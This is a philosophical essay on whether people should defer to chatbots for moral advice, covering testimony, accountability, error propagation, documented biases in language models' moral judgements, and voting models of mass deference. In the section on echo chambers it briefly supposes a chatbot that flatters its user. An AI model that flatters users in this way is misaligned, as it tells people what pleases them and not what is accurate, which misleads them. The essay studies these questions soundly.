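The advisers differ most when the man comes back with a question. Suppose he learns that his uncle bought a laptop last week and agreed to take this one only as a favour. Ruth can see that the main reason for selling to his uncle no longer applies. She would probably tell the man to ring his uncle and ask whether he minds.

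Owen doesn't know whether the verdict still holds, because he doesn't know what it was based on. At best, he can admit this and suggest that the man ask someone else. When the adviser is also deferring, the man loses someone who can explain the verdict and recognise an exception to it. If he was purely deferring, he didn't rely on those abilities when he first asked, so he may not notice the loss until circumstances change.

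The chatbot will answer the new question as readily as the old one. Its answer will probably be right, because the case is simple, but the man can't tell that from how well the answer reads. He can see that Owen doesn't know, which gives him a reason to look elsewhere. If the question is too hard for the chatbot, he may still get a confident paragraph.

For someone who wants explanations, then, the chatbot may be a much better adviser than Owen and nearly as good as Ruth. Ruth's main advantage is that the man may have reason to think her explanations and verdicts come from the same good judgement, perhaps because he has seen how she treats people. This advantage would be smaller if he barely knew her.

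### Can an adviser give people understanding it lacks?

Another person's words can clearly help someone understand in at least one way. Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, describes a student who is stuck on a proof of De Morgan's theorems, which are basic results in logic. Her professor suggests assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction, and the student then finds the proof and understands it. Boyd points out that the hint would have worked equally well coming from a classmate who was terrible at logic.

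A chatbot could help the man in the same way by asking whether his uncle has stopped looking for a laptop. If the question makes him see why the promise matters, he understands this himself, even if the chatbot doesn't. He would still understand it if he later learned that the chatbot was unreliable, just as the student would still have her proof. The Socratic advisers that some ethicists want would help people in this way.

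Boyd regards the hint as only a cause of the student's understanding, because her justification doesn't depend on the professor. He thinks testimony can sometimes do more. In one of his cases, a girl named Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but hasn't thought about her brother. After she hits him, their mother tells her that this is just as wrong. Sarah connects this to what she already understands about her sister, and now understands why she shouldn't hit her brother.

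Boyd calls such testimony cooperative, because Sarah's belief rests in significant part on her own grasp of the reasons. He calls testimony predominantly deferential when the listener contributes little beyond understanding the words. But Sarah still relies on her mother, and if she stopped trusting her mother on moral questions, she would lose both the belief and the understanding. Some readers will doubt this last claim, because a child who has seen her brother cry might well keep the belief whatever she came to think of her mother.

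An extra link needn't do any harm here. A babysitter who had only heard the mother's remark could repeat it to Sarah, and Sarah would understand just as well, because all she needed was the remark and what she already knew about her sister. The man with the laptop could learn from Owen in the same way if Owen happened to say that backing out on an uncle is no better than backing out on a friend.

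The method depends on the adviser being right. In another of Boyd's cases, Sascha already thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, and his sister stops him ordering cuttlefish by telling him that they are really smart. If cuttlefish were no smarter than oysters, he would have a false belief about them and would only feel that he understood why eating them was wrong. A chatbot that invents a fact about the uncle could mislead the man just as easily.

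A user can also defer to a chatbot about every reason it gives. Boyd quotes an example from Andreas Mogensen in which a friend tells Danielle that a war is unjust and explains why, and Danielle takes the whole explanation on trust. She seems to depend on her friend as much as if she had heard only the verdict. Some philosophers would object that a speaker who gives reasons is arguing rather than testifying. Jones and Schroeter (2014) reply that people can in principle learn about reasons through testimony. That seems correct, so getting reasons from a chatbot doesn't guarantee that the user has judged anything for himself.

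It is harder to say whether a user can gain knowledge by trusting a chatbot that has none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes a general question about whether a speaker must know something for a listener to learn it. Boyd assumes so, but Jennifer Lackey's best-known example suggests otherwise. A religious schoolteacher rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately, because she thinks teachers should present what the evidence best supports. Her pupils seem to come to know that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

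The example supports the idea that an adviser can pass along something it lacks. Greco, in *The Transmission of Knowledge*, similarly holds that only some of the knowledge people get from testimony counts as transmitted. Lackey's teacher may understand the theory very well, answer the pupils' questions about it and invent new examples, but she doesn't believe it. She is therefore a good model for a chatbot that handles moral reasons competently without holding moral views, but not for one that produces reasons without grasping them.

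The teacher in Lackey's example gives accurate lessons because biologists have tested the theory she teaches and she takes care to follow the evidence. A chatbot's moral verdicts depend on writers who disagreed with one another and raters who may have been guessing. The example shows that a link in the chain can pass on knowledge without belief when something else keeps it accurate, so it is not a general reason to trust chatbots on morals.

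### Who answers for the advice?

Owen can't explain his verdict, but the man can still complain to him if it turns out badly. Owen chose to give advice about something he hadn't thought through, and he might reasonably feel embarrassed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that nobody can hold a chatbot to account in this way, and that this affects whether people should believe what it tells them.

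Sparrow and Flenady start from the widespread view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. They think this is because remorse and punishment make no sense for something without an expressive face and body, but they say their argument would work as well with any other explanation. They then adopt Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. The speaker commits to defending the claim with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave hasn't really asserted it.

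If machines can't be responsible for anything, they can't assert anything either. According to Sparrow and Flenady, a machine's outputs are no reason for belief unless a person vouches for them. People rarely notice this "testimony gap" because someone has usually vouched for the machines they use. A person who vouches for an output has to answer for it if others challenge it, and "the machine said so" is only an excuse.

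It isn't clear who could vouch for a chatbot's moral verdicts. A developer might honestly promise that the chatbot's answers usually match what its raters approved of, but that is a much weaker promise than that the answers are right. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it may be unfair to hold people responsible for outputs they could not check, which would apply to a developer who has never heard of the man or his uncle.

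The best reply draws on a point that Sparrow and Flenady concede. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. The parrot asserts nothing, but people can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they can from a light sensor. Evidence of this kind doesn't require anyone to accept responsibility. A hiker who finds an old thermometer with no maker's name can test it in ice and boiling water, and then has good reason to believe its readings.

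Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the hiker is now vouching for the thermometer himself. They say that someone may watch a machine's outputs, conclude that the outputs track something, and take responsibility for relying on them. They also say that a good track record can be enough, without a full explanation of how the machine works. But if users can do their own vouching, the testimony gap is much less of a barrier to belief than it first appears, although users still lack someone else to hold to account.

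The reply works less well for moral verdicts than for thermometers. The man could test a chatbot on moral questions whose answers he is sure of, and a good score would be some evidence in its favour. But he doesn't need advice on those questions. It is difficult to establish whether good results on easy questions carry over to hard ones, because there is no known standard for checking moral verdicts in the way that boiling water can be used to check a thermometer.

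The testimony gap also matters only to the extent that the man defers. If the reply makes him see for himself that backing out would let his uncle down, nobody has to vouch for the chatbot, except perhaps for any facts it supplied.

### Passing the buck

According to Hazlett, someone who believes a claim on another person's word is entitled to refer challenges to the speaker, and to blame the speaker if the claim is false. If you repeat what a historian told you about General Grant's drinking, and a friend asks for the evidence, you can send the friend to the historian. Sometimes the speaker refers the challenge to someone else in turn, but Hazlett says that we expect the chain to end with someone who has evidence of their own.

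In Owen's case, it stops with the columnist, who had reasons for the verdict. With a chatbot, it may not stop with anyone. The writers whose text trained the model had reasons for their views on promises, but perhaps none of them considered a case like this one, and the man can't find out who they were. Owen's chain may be hard to trace, but every link in it is a person who can answer a question. This is probably the clearest example of something the user loses when the extra link is a chatbot rather than another person.

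In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asks whether someone who trusts moral testimony can shift blame, or demands for justification, to the speaker. She considers three ways this might happen and ends with an account based on shared agency. The laptop case suggests why this account might be promising. If Ruth and the man decide together what he should do, it seems natural for her to share some of the responsibility for the sale itself. It is much harder to see how a chatbot could share it if, as Sparrow and Flenady argue, machines can't be responsible at all.

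Even with a human adviser, the man would keep much of the blame. If Owen had told him to take the $300 and he did, he could fairly be annoyed with Owen for the bad advice, but his uncle would still have a fair complaint against him. Boyd retells an example from Philip Nickel in which someone refuses to lend a friend money for rent and can only say that his mother advised against it. "The chatbot told me so" would satisfy the uncle no better, and he couldn't contact its author to complain.

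## Do moral errors grow along the chain, and can a user catch them?

Suppose Ruth gets yes-or-no moral questions right 80% of the time, and Owen repeats her answers to anyone who asks, but accidentally reverses one in ten. His listeners hear the right answer if Ruth was right and he repeats her correctly, which happens 72% of the time. They also hear it if Ruth was wrong and he reverses her answer, which happens 2% of the time, for a total of 74%. If one of these listeners repeats Owen's answers with the same error rate, accuracy drops to 69%.

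In general, if the source is right with probability p and each link copies faithfully with probability r, the accuracy after n links is

1/2 + (p − 1/2)(2r − 1)^n

Here p − 1/2 is Ruth's advantage over tossing a coin. Each link multiplies that advantage by 2r − 1, which is 0.8 when r is 0.9. After ten such links, about a tenth of the advantage remains, and accuracy is about 53%. With perfect copying, the advantage stays the same however long the chain is.

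The formula assumes that moral questions have right answers. Someone who doubts this can take "right" to mean what Ruth would conclude if she knew all the facts and thought carefully. The formula also slightly overstates accuracy when there are more than two options, because a second slip may then not repair the first. If there were many ways to be wrong, slips would rarely cancel out, and accuracy after two links would be nearer 65%.

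### Learning from many writers

Because a chatbot learns from many people, the end of a chain can be more reliable than the people at its start. Suppose 101 writers each get a question right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A model that reproduced their majority view would be right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more of them would rarely get the same question wrong. If the man with the laptop then misremembered one answer in ten, he would still be right 88% of the time. He would be right only 58% of the time if his source were a single writer.

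A real chatbot may not reproduce the majority view. If 60% of writers give one answer and 40% give another, a model that answered in those proportions would be no more accurate than one writer picked at random. Post-training can make the model favour one answer, but then a much smaller group of people decides which one.

The result depends most on whether the writers share a prejudice. Suppose they are still right 60% of the time on average, but a common prejudice affects one question in five. Each writer is right 40% of the time on those questions and 65% of the time on the others. The majority will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on about 98% of the affected ones. Its overall accuracy falls to about 80%, and adding ten thousand more writers with the same prejudice would not raise it. On the affected questions, the man would do far better to ask one writer at random,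 who would be right 40% of the time.

Pooling therefore removes the mistakes that writers make separately but entrenches the ones they share. Today's models probably have some of these shared mistakes. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* notes that most of the text they learn from is Western in origin, so the writers are likely to share assumptions that people elsewhere would dispute. This doesn't show which side is wrong, but when writers share assumptions, their number is only weak evidence that their common view is reliable.

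### Inherited errors and added errors

A chatbot inherits an error if the writers or raters made it first. Other errors are added by the training process or by the way a question is worded. To tell the two apart, researchers can give models and people the same dilemmas. If people show the same tendency as the model, it is probably inherited; otherwise it is probably added.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the moral decisions of language models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the other dilemmas, which set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing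 nothing even when acting would have equally good or better results.

A second study, with 490 people, replicated the omission bias and found another bias that the human participants did not have. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Similarly, a man choosing between selling to his uncle and selling online could get opposite advice depending on which option he asked about.

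The omission bias looks partly inherited, since people have it too, and partly added, since the models had more of it. The bias towards "no" looks wholly added. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably arise during that fine-tuning. If so, Owen's random slips poorly represent the errors at this link, because a fine-tuned model may make the same mistake for everyone who words the question in the same way.

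Whether the omission bias is an error is debatable, because many people, including quite a few moral philosophers, think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A developer who trained a chatbot to ignore the difference would be taking a side. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that choosing which biases to remove is an ethical decision. The bias towards "no" is much harder to defend, because the two questions about the phone call are about the same choice.

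The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now old, but related problems persist in newer ones. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, the newest being two versions of Qwen3.5, on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In one version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it anyway, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

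The smaller Qwen3.5 model answered "no" to both versions in 27% of the pairs, and the larger one in 17%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Gemini's 6% understates how often its chosen outcome reversed between versions, because it also answered "yes" to both in 23% of the pairs.

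These rates probably overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which an AI model gave conflicting answers when it played the roles of different schools of moral philosophy. The average rate was 30% on these scenarios, against 17% on a random selection from the full set. Doing nothing also always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word. No people took the test, so it cannot show whether newer models still have a stronger bias than people.

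Even the format of a question can affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Few users make a chatbot choose between labelled options, so the size of any of these biases may be different in ordinary conversation.

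A user can catch some added errors fairly easily. If the man asks both whether he should sell to his uncle and whether he should sell online, ideally in separate conversations, and the answers contradict each other, he should rely on neither. Asking the chatbot to check itself seems less dependable. The average rate of double "no" answers rose when Lee and colleagues told models to argue against a tentative answer before answering again, and also when they told models to imagine the reversed version of the scenario. The rate fell when they asked for a moral principle first, but partly because models sometimes answered "yes" to both versions instead.

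### Choosing an adviser on a cognitive island

A chatbot may express an inherited prejudice however the user words the question, so rewording it may not expose the prejudice. The user would have to see that the advice was bad or have some other reason to distrust the chatbot.

In many fields, outsiders can test experts. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether her car starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Some fields have no such test but are linked to fields that have one. Few people can judge particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field with neither a test nor such a link a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognize other experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

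The results of moral advice can be visible too, but the man needs moral judgement to interpret them. If he takes the $300 and his uncle stops speaking to him, that may be evidence that the advice was bad. But a touchy uncle might have stopped speaking to him over nothing, and a forgiving one might have hidden his disappointment. Someone who lacks moral judgement therefore can't use the uncle's reaction to test the advice. Nguyen leaves open whether any field is a perfect island, and thinks the idea is useful for fields that come close.

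Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need moral advice lack the judgement to recognise a good adviser, while anyone with that judgement doesn't need the advice. He called this the credentials problem. If he is right, moral experts are no use to anybody, even if they exist.

Nguyen replies that Cholbi has considered only complete novices and complete experts, when nearly everyone is somewhere in between. In one of his examples, a man has generally good moral judgement but tends to miss racial insensitivity. The man's friend Jed is sensible about the moral questions they both understand, so the man has reason to trust Jed about the ones he finds difficult. When Jed objects to his Halloween costume, he chooses another, even though he doesn't see the problem. People can also recognise advisers who are better judges than they are. If someone's arguments keep changing your mind, and your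 old opinions keep looking naive afterwards, you have good evidence that they are the better judge.

This seems a convincing answer to Cholbi. But trusting Jed about costumes because he is sensible about other things assumes that moral abilities tend to occur together. That may be less true of a chatbot, which can reason well about promises and still contradict itself when a question is reworded.

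A blind spot the man shares with his whole society is a more serious problem. Jed can help because he doesn't have his friend's blind spot. A chatbot that learned from people much like the man may well have it, and then its agreement will reassure him when it shouldn't. Suppose he and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

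### Runaway echo chambers

Nguyen thinks people can find good moral advisers only if their own judgement is already fairly good. Someone with badly flawed judgement will tend to admire advisers with the same flaws. The advisers' agreement will make him more confident, and he will then choose his next adviser even less wisely. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and gives the example of a man who looks up to pick-up artists and learns from them to lie to women.

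On a cognitive island, a person can seek second opinions, listen to them carefully, and still go further wrong, because he uses the same faulty judgement to choose whom to ask. Echo chambers often form because broadcasters teach an audience to distrust everyone else, or because listeners would rather feel comfortable than be right, but on a cognitive island one can form without either. Sarah McGrath makes a related point about settling moral disputes. Doctors can test people's sight, but there is no comparable test of moral vision that both sides would accept.

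Chatbots could weaken this trap, because people often choose one that came with their phone or helps them at work, not one whose morals they admire. The would-be pick-up artist may therefore get better advice from a chatbot than from the friends he has picked. But he can also reword the question until he likes the answer, or switch to a chatbot that flatters him.

The developer has the same problem earlier in the chain. Its staff must decide which raters to hire and which answers to reward, using only their own moral judgement. If that judgement is flawed, they may choose raters who share the flaw and take the raters' agreement as confirmation.

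Learning from everyone without choosing may not avoid this problem. Pre-training on a huge body of text comes fairly close to learning this way. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let themselves be influenced by everyone they meet. This policy worked well only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. A prejudice that most writers hold firmly would presumably spread under such a policy.

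Even a user who can spot some bad advice won't always gain by overruling the chatbot. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, the man rejects half of its wrong answers but also a tenth of its right ones. If the chatbot is right 74% of the time, his corrections raise his accuracy to about 80%. If it is right 95% of the time, they lower his accuracy to 88%, because he rejects more right answers than wrong ones. So how far he should trust his own judgement depends on how often the chatbot is right, which he has trouble finding out.

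### Where does moral knowledge enter the chain?

Copying cannot make a belief more accurate unless the source was usually wrong, so a chain's reliability must come from something other than copying. A natural explanation is that someone at the start saw for themselves that, say, breaking promises hurts people who rely on them. Tristram McPherson argues that ethical knowledge can't be testimony "all the way down", because testimony is good evidence only if the speaker knows what they are talking about, and the first speaker had nobody to learn from.

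In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Jones (2025) discusses a view he calls testimonial foundationalism. On this view, being told that an act is wrong gives a person some justification for believing it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable, and nothing else provides basic justification for moral beliefs. Jones thinks philosophers have dismissed this view too quickly, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

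His most interesting argument is that there are no moral prodigies. Some children do mathematics at the level of highly trained adults, but adults don't go to ten-year-olds for advice about a failing marriage. If people could discover moral truths by intuition, as some philosophers think they discover mathematical ones, a few gifted children should have done so. Testimonial foundationalism predicts that there will be no moral prodigies, because on that view children can learn morals only from what others tell them.

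A simpler explanation for the absence of moral prodigies is that moral wisdom takes experience. A gifted child can explore prime numbers from her bedroom, but she hasn't yet been married, had a job or seen a parent dying. Jones considers a similar reply and finds it suspicious that intuition should need so much help in morals and so little in mathematics. But the two subjects do differ in this way, because answering most moral questions depends partly on knowing what an act would do to somebody. The absence of prodigies seems to support the need for experience at least as well as it supports the need for testimony.

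Jones addresses the problem of the first speaker by imagining a caveman called Ugg, who tells Grugg that it is wrong to harm the other cave dwellers. If the objection is right, Grugg can't learn this from Ugg unless Ugg already knew it. Jones replies that Ugg only needs to be reliable, and supports this partly with two cases from Jennifer Lackey. In one, a schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately without believing it. In the other, a hospital wrongly tells Hans that his operation will make him hallucinate trees. When Hans later sees a real tree, he has lost his justification for believing in it, but a friend who hears about the tree from him and doesn't know about the operation still seems justified.

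The reply may show that Grugg still has knowledge, but it doesn't explain why Ugg was reliable. Hans was reliable because he could see the tree in front of him. Jones says that every theory of moral knowledge has to explain reliability, and that testimonial foundationalists can use whichever explanation works for the others. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives a chatbot user no reason to think that any particular chain is accurate.

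Jones also discusses a difficulty he calls justification laundering. If someone asserts a moral claim on a whim and later hears it back from another person, the theory implies that he is now justified in believing it. The same could happen with a chatbot if a man posted a hunch on a forum and years later got it back as advice. Jones answers that rival theories allow similar moves. For instance, a person whose beliefs conflict could make them coherent by dropping one at random. But this shows at most that justification can be easy to get on several theories, and the man's hunch is no more likely to be right because a chatbot repeated it.

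So the important question is how much first-hand judgement the chain contains, and such judgement can enter after the first link too. A writer who once lost money when a buyer backed out has some. A rater who thinks a case through adds more, but one who approves an answer because it resembles other approved answers is only copying. Unless he defers completely, the man can also contribute, because he, unlike the chatbot, knows his uncle.

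### Is approval evidence of quality?

People tend to like moral advice from AI systems. Researchers have studied this with moral Turing tests, in which participants compare moral answers from humans and machines without being told which is which. Participants guess the source, judge which answer is better, or do both.

In an early study from 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found that American participants rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. The participants could also tell more often than chance which answers came from GPT-4, perhaps because those answers were better written. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with a more demanding standard, the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

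A Google DeepMind study gives some idea of what such ratings measure. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether a human or an AI had written it. People identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for human answers, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the AI's. But they agreed less with an answer when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

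Length, typing errors and the use of "I" also affected agreement or people's guesses about the source, though these features have little to do with whether an answer is right. The study is less current than its date suggests because at least some of the machine answers came from two GPT-3.5 models, which are several generations old. Its findings about the human judges may hold up better than those about the machines.

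Approval is still some evidence that advice is good. Most people have some moral judgement, as Nguyen points out against Cholbi, and would probably reject plainly cruel advice. But a shared liking for fluent and balanced prose works like a prejudice that all 101 writers share, and asking more people won't remove it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes a similar warning from Maier that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling".

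Approval is even weaker evidence when raters' preferences have already shaped the model. Such a model is likely to get high ratings from new raters whether it has learned to give good moral advice or only advice that people like, so their approval is not an independent check on the original raters' approval.

### Tests of moral competence

A better test would assess each of the skills that go into a moral judgement. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and some ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Other people then chose the better of two responses on each of these points.

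The first experiment used cases from published research, which usually make it obvious what matters morally. No model did worse than the ordinary people on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did better on four. The second experiment used twelve new cases that avoided morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. Based on its score, judges would prefer its list to the human one about 41% of the time.

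Kilov and colleagues conclude that tests with tidy cases overestimate models' moral competence. The result supports this for some models, but GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were not clearly worse than people even on the new cases. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to rewrite those cases. In both experiments, the researchers compared each model's first response to a case with the best of several human responses, which favored the people. Newer models have since replaced all six and may be better at finding what matters.

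Surprisingly, professional philosophers did no better than ordinary participants on any of the skills in the new cases. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas. But the judges were ordinary people too, and they might have missed anything subtle the philosophers noticed. This is Cholbi's credentials problem again, and it also limits what the experiment can show about models, because the experiment measures each of its five skills of moral judgement by the judges' approval.

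Few other tests avoid these difficulties. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Three-quarters compared the models' answers with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers. Nearly all used cases where someone had already picked out the relevant facts, and none checked whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing whether models are consistent, give adequate reasons and stay within the range of reasonable opinion. These tests don't require agreement on the right answer, but a model with a widespread prejudice could pass all of them, because the prejudice can be consistent and most people may find it reasonable.

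Models' trouble with messy cases still matters when users summarise their dilemmas for a chatbot, because the user then decides what is relevant, and his judgement may be the problem. If the man doesn't realise that it matters whether his uncle turned down another laptop, he won't mention it, and the chatbot will give sensible advice about a different case. The chatbot could avoid this by asking, but only three of the 69 papers tested whether models can tell when they need more information. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models did better than people at identifying what other information would help, but the researchers had prompted the models to do so.

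## Can deferring be right for one person and harmful when many do it?

Suppose the head of a school has to decide whether to expel a boy who brought a knife to class because he was afraid of being attacked. Such cases come up regularly, and over the years the head has noticed that Ruth, one of his teachers, judges them better than he does. Say she is right 90% of the time and he is right 60%. By following her advice instead of his own judgement, he will treat about 10 pupils in every hundred wrongly rather than about 40.

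Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, bases his argument for deferring on this kind of risk. According to *Moral Deference*, a summary of the argument, the main premise is that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when all else is equal. The head can reduce that risk by deferring to Ruth, so on this argument he ought to defer. Enoch thinks deferring in such cases can even be admirable.

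A pessimist can answer that the head won't understand the decisions he makes by deferring. But if he decides for himself, thirty more pupils in every hundred will suffer for the sake of his moral education, and they could reasonably object. Howell and Hills might accept much of this, since both allow that some adults do better to defer.

Enoch thinks deference is often right but seems fishy because moral judgements are often tied to emotions, and these emotions should be about the particular thing that is good or bad, which here is a frightened boy losing his place at school. Someone who has only Ruth's verdict can feel bad about doing "whatever is wrong", but that is an odd thing to feel bad about. On this account, people should feel the same unease about any opaque evidence, which suggests that an act is wrong without showing what is wrong with it. That fits Howell's man with amnesia, whose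 only evidence about abortion is his own former opinion.

### What the argument requires of a model

Enoch's argument doesn't seem to require an adviser that understands morality or can be held responsible for its advice. Reliable evidence is enough, even if it is opaque. If a model were right about these cases 90% of the time, and the head knew this, he would have the same reason to follow it as he has to follow Ruth.

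He would have to know it, though, and users have trouble finding out how reliable a chatbot is on hard moral questions. The model would also have to do well with only his descriptions of the cases, whereas Ruth has met the boy.

The head also needs to know how much harm the adviser's mistakes do. If a model is wrong a quarter as often as he is, but each of its mistakes does five times as much harm, he will do more harm by following it. Enoch's premise allows for this, because it applies only when other things are equal.

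The argument considers one person's decision and takes everybody else's behaviour as given. This is harmless when people make their decisions separately. Suppose a thousand head teachers each face a decision like this one, and each would be right 60% of the time on their own. If they all follow a model that is right 90% of the time, the expected number of wrong decisions falls from 400 to 100. The remaining mistakes may all fall on the same kind of pupil, which would be unfair, but there would be far fewer mistakes overall. So deferring doesn't become a bad idea just because others do it too.

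It can become a bad idea when many people's judgements feed into a single decision, as they do in a vote.

### A vote on assisted dying

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem, a mathematical result about when groups judge better than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

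If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups gain much more. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that 10,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would have a correct majority 98% of the time.

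Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether to legalise assisted dying, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 600 will vote the right way, give or take 15. The majority would be wrong in fewer than one in a billion such votes.

Now suppose 300 of them copy a model that is right 90% of the time. This raises the average voter's accuracy from 60% to about 69%, because 30% of voters are now as accurate as the model. But when the model is wrong, all 300 copiers vote the wrong way, and only about 420 of the other 701 vote the right way, well short of the 501 votes needed. The majority is now right only when the model is, or 90% of the time.

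In general, let p be the accuracy of the independent voters and c the share of people who copy. When the model is wrong, the only correct votes come from the independent voters, and they make up a share (1 − c)p of the total. The majority survives the model's mistake if this is more than half. Rearranging (1 − c)p > 1/2 gives

c < 1 − 1/(2p)

If people are right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the threshold is one sixth, or about 167 of the 1,001 voters. It falls to 9% if they are right 55% of the time and rises to 29% if they are right 70% of the time. This is a version of a classical model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability.

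No single copier does much damage. With 100 copiers, the majority is still right more than 99.9% of the time, but with 200 its accuracy falls to just over 90%. Each copier gets a much more reliable belief, and their own vote almost never decides the result. So copying can make sense for every voter who does it and still make the result worse.

A voter could in principle believe the model but vote for whatever she thought before she asked it. If everyone did this, the majority would almost always be right, because each vote would add information that only that voter can add. Her final opinion may contain very little of that information. But she would sometimes be voting for an option that she thinks is probably wrong. If she was right 60% of the time on her own and the model disagrees with her, there is an 86% chance that the model is right.

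The size of the group matters too. A committee of nine people who are each right 60% of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote only 73% of the time, so its members would do better to adopt the model's answer. Without the model's help, a group needs about 41 such members before its majority is more accurate than the model. Copying a good model could therefore improve the decisions of a hospital ethics committee but worsen those of a national electorate, even if the members of both were equally competent.

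### Taking advice without losing independence

Estlund argues that voters can follow an opinion leader and still be independent of each other. In his example, a leader who doesn't vote is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time, as independence requires (0.6 × 0.6). Estlund compares them with voters who would be right 55% of the time without deferring, so following the leader also makes them more accurate.

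Estlund's example works only because the two voters' mistakes follow an unusual pattern. The voters always agree when the leader is wrong, but they disagree more often than chance would predict when the leader is right, and this cancels out the extra agreement. Ordinary deference is unlikely to produce this pattern. The pattern also can't extend to a large electorate, because three people voting yes or no can't all disagree with one another. With Estlund's figures, it becomes impossible once there are more than 96 voters. His example therefore shows that influence and independence are compatible in principle, but it gives little reason to think they would be compatible for a chatbot with millions of users.

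A more promising option is for voters to use advice as a reason to think again. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that people should never form moral judgements on the basis of testimony but may sometimes revise them because of it. Suppose you work out your share of a restaurant bill as £17.88, and the other nine diners all get £17.99. Their answers suggest that you made a mistake, even if they don't show where. Disagreement about a moral question could likewise give someone a reason to check their thinking or become less confident.

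This should appeal to pessimists, because a person who becomes less sure that euthanasia is wrong hasn't adopted a new moral belief, so the complaint that she doesn't understand her belief doesn't apply. Lee, Robson and Sinclair are unsure whether moral testimony can play this role as widely as ordinary testimony does, partly because moral judgements are closely connected to action.

Rechecking could also preserve most of the independence that copying destroys. Suppose all 1,001 voters consult the model and think again whenever it disagrees with them. When the model is right, 30% of the voters who were wrong see their mistake, which raises the share of correct votes from 60% to 72%. When it is wrong, 10% of the voters who were right switch to the wrong answer, which lowers the share to 54%, still a majority. Average accuracy is about 70%, slightly better than in the copying example, and the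 majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

The result depends on people keeping their answers when they are right and the model is wrong. If more than one in six of them switched, the majority would usually make the model's mistakes too, as it does when too many people copy the model. In the AdviceAI experiments, recommendations shifted people's answers but seldom reversed them. Real voters may therefore be closer to rechecking than to copying, though the participants may just have moved towards the advice without thinking again.

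### How many opinions are there really?

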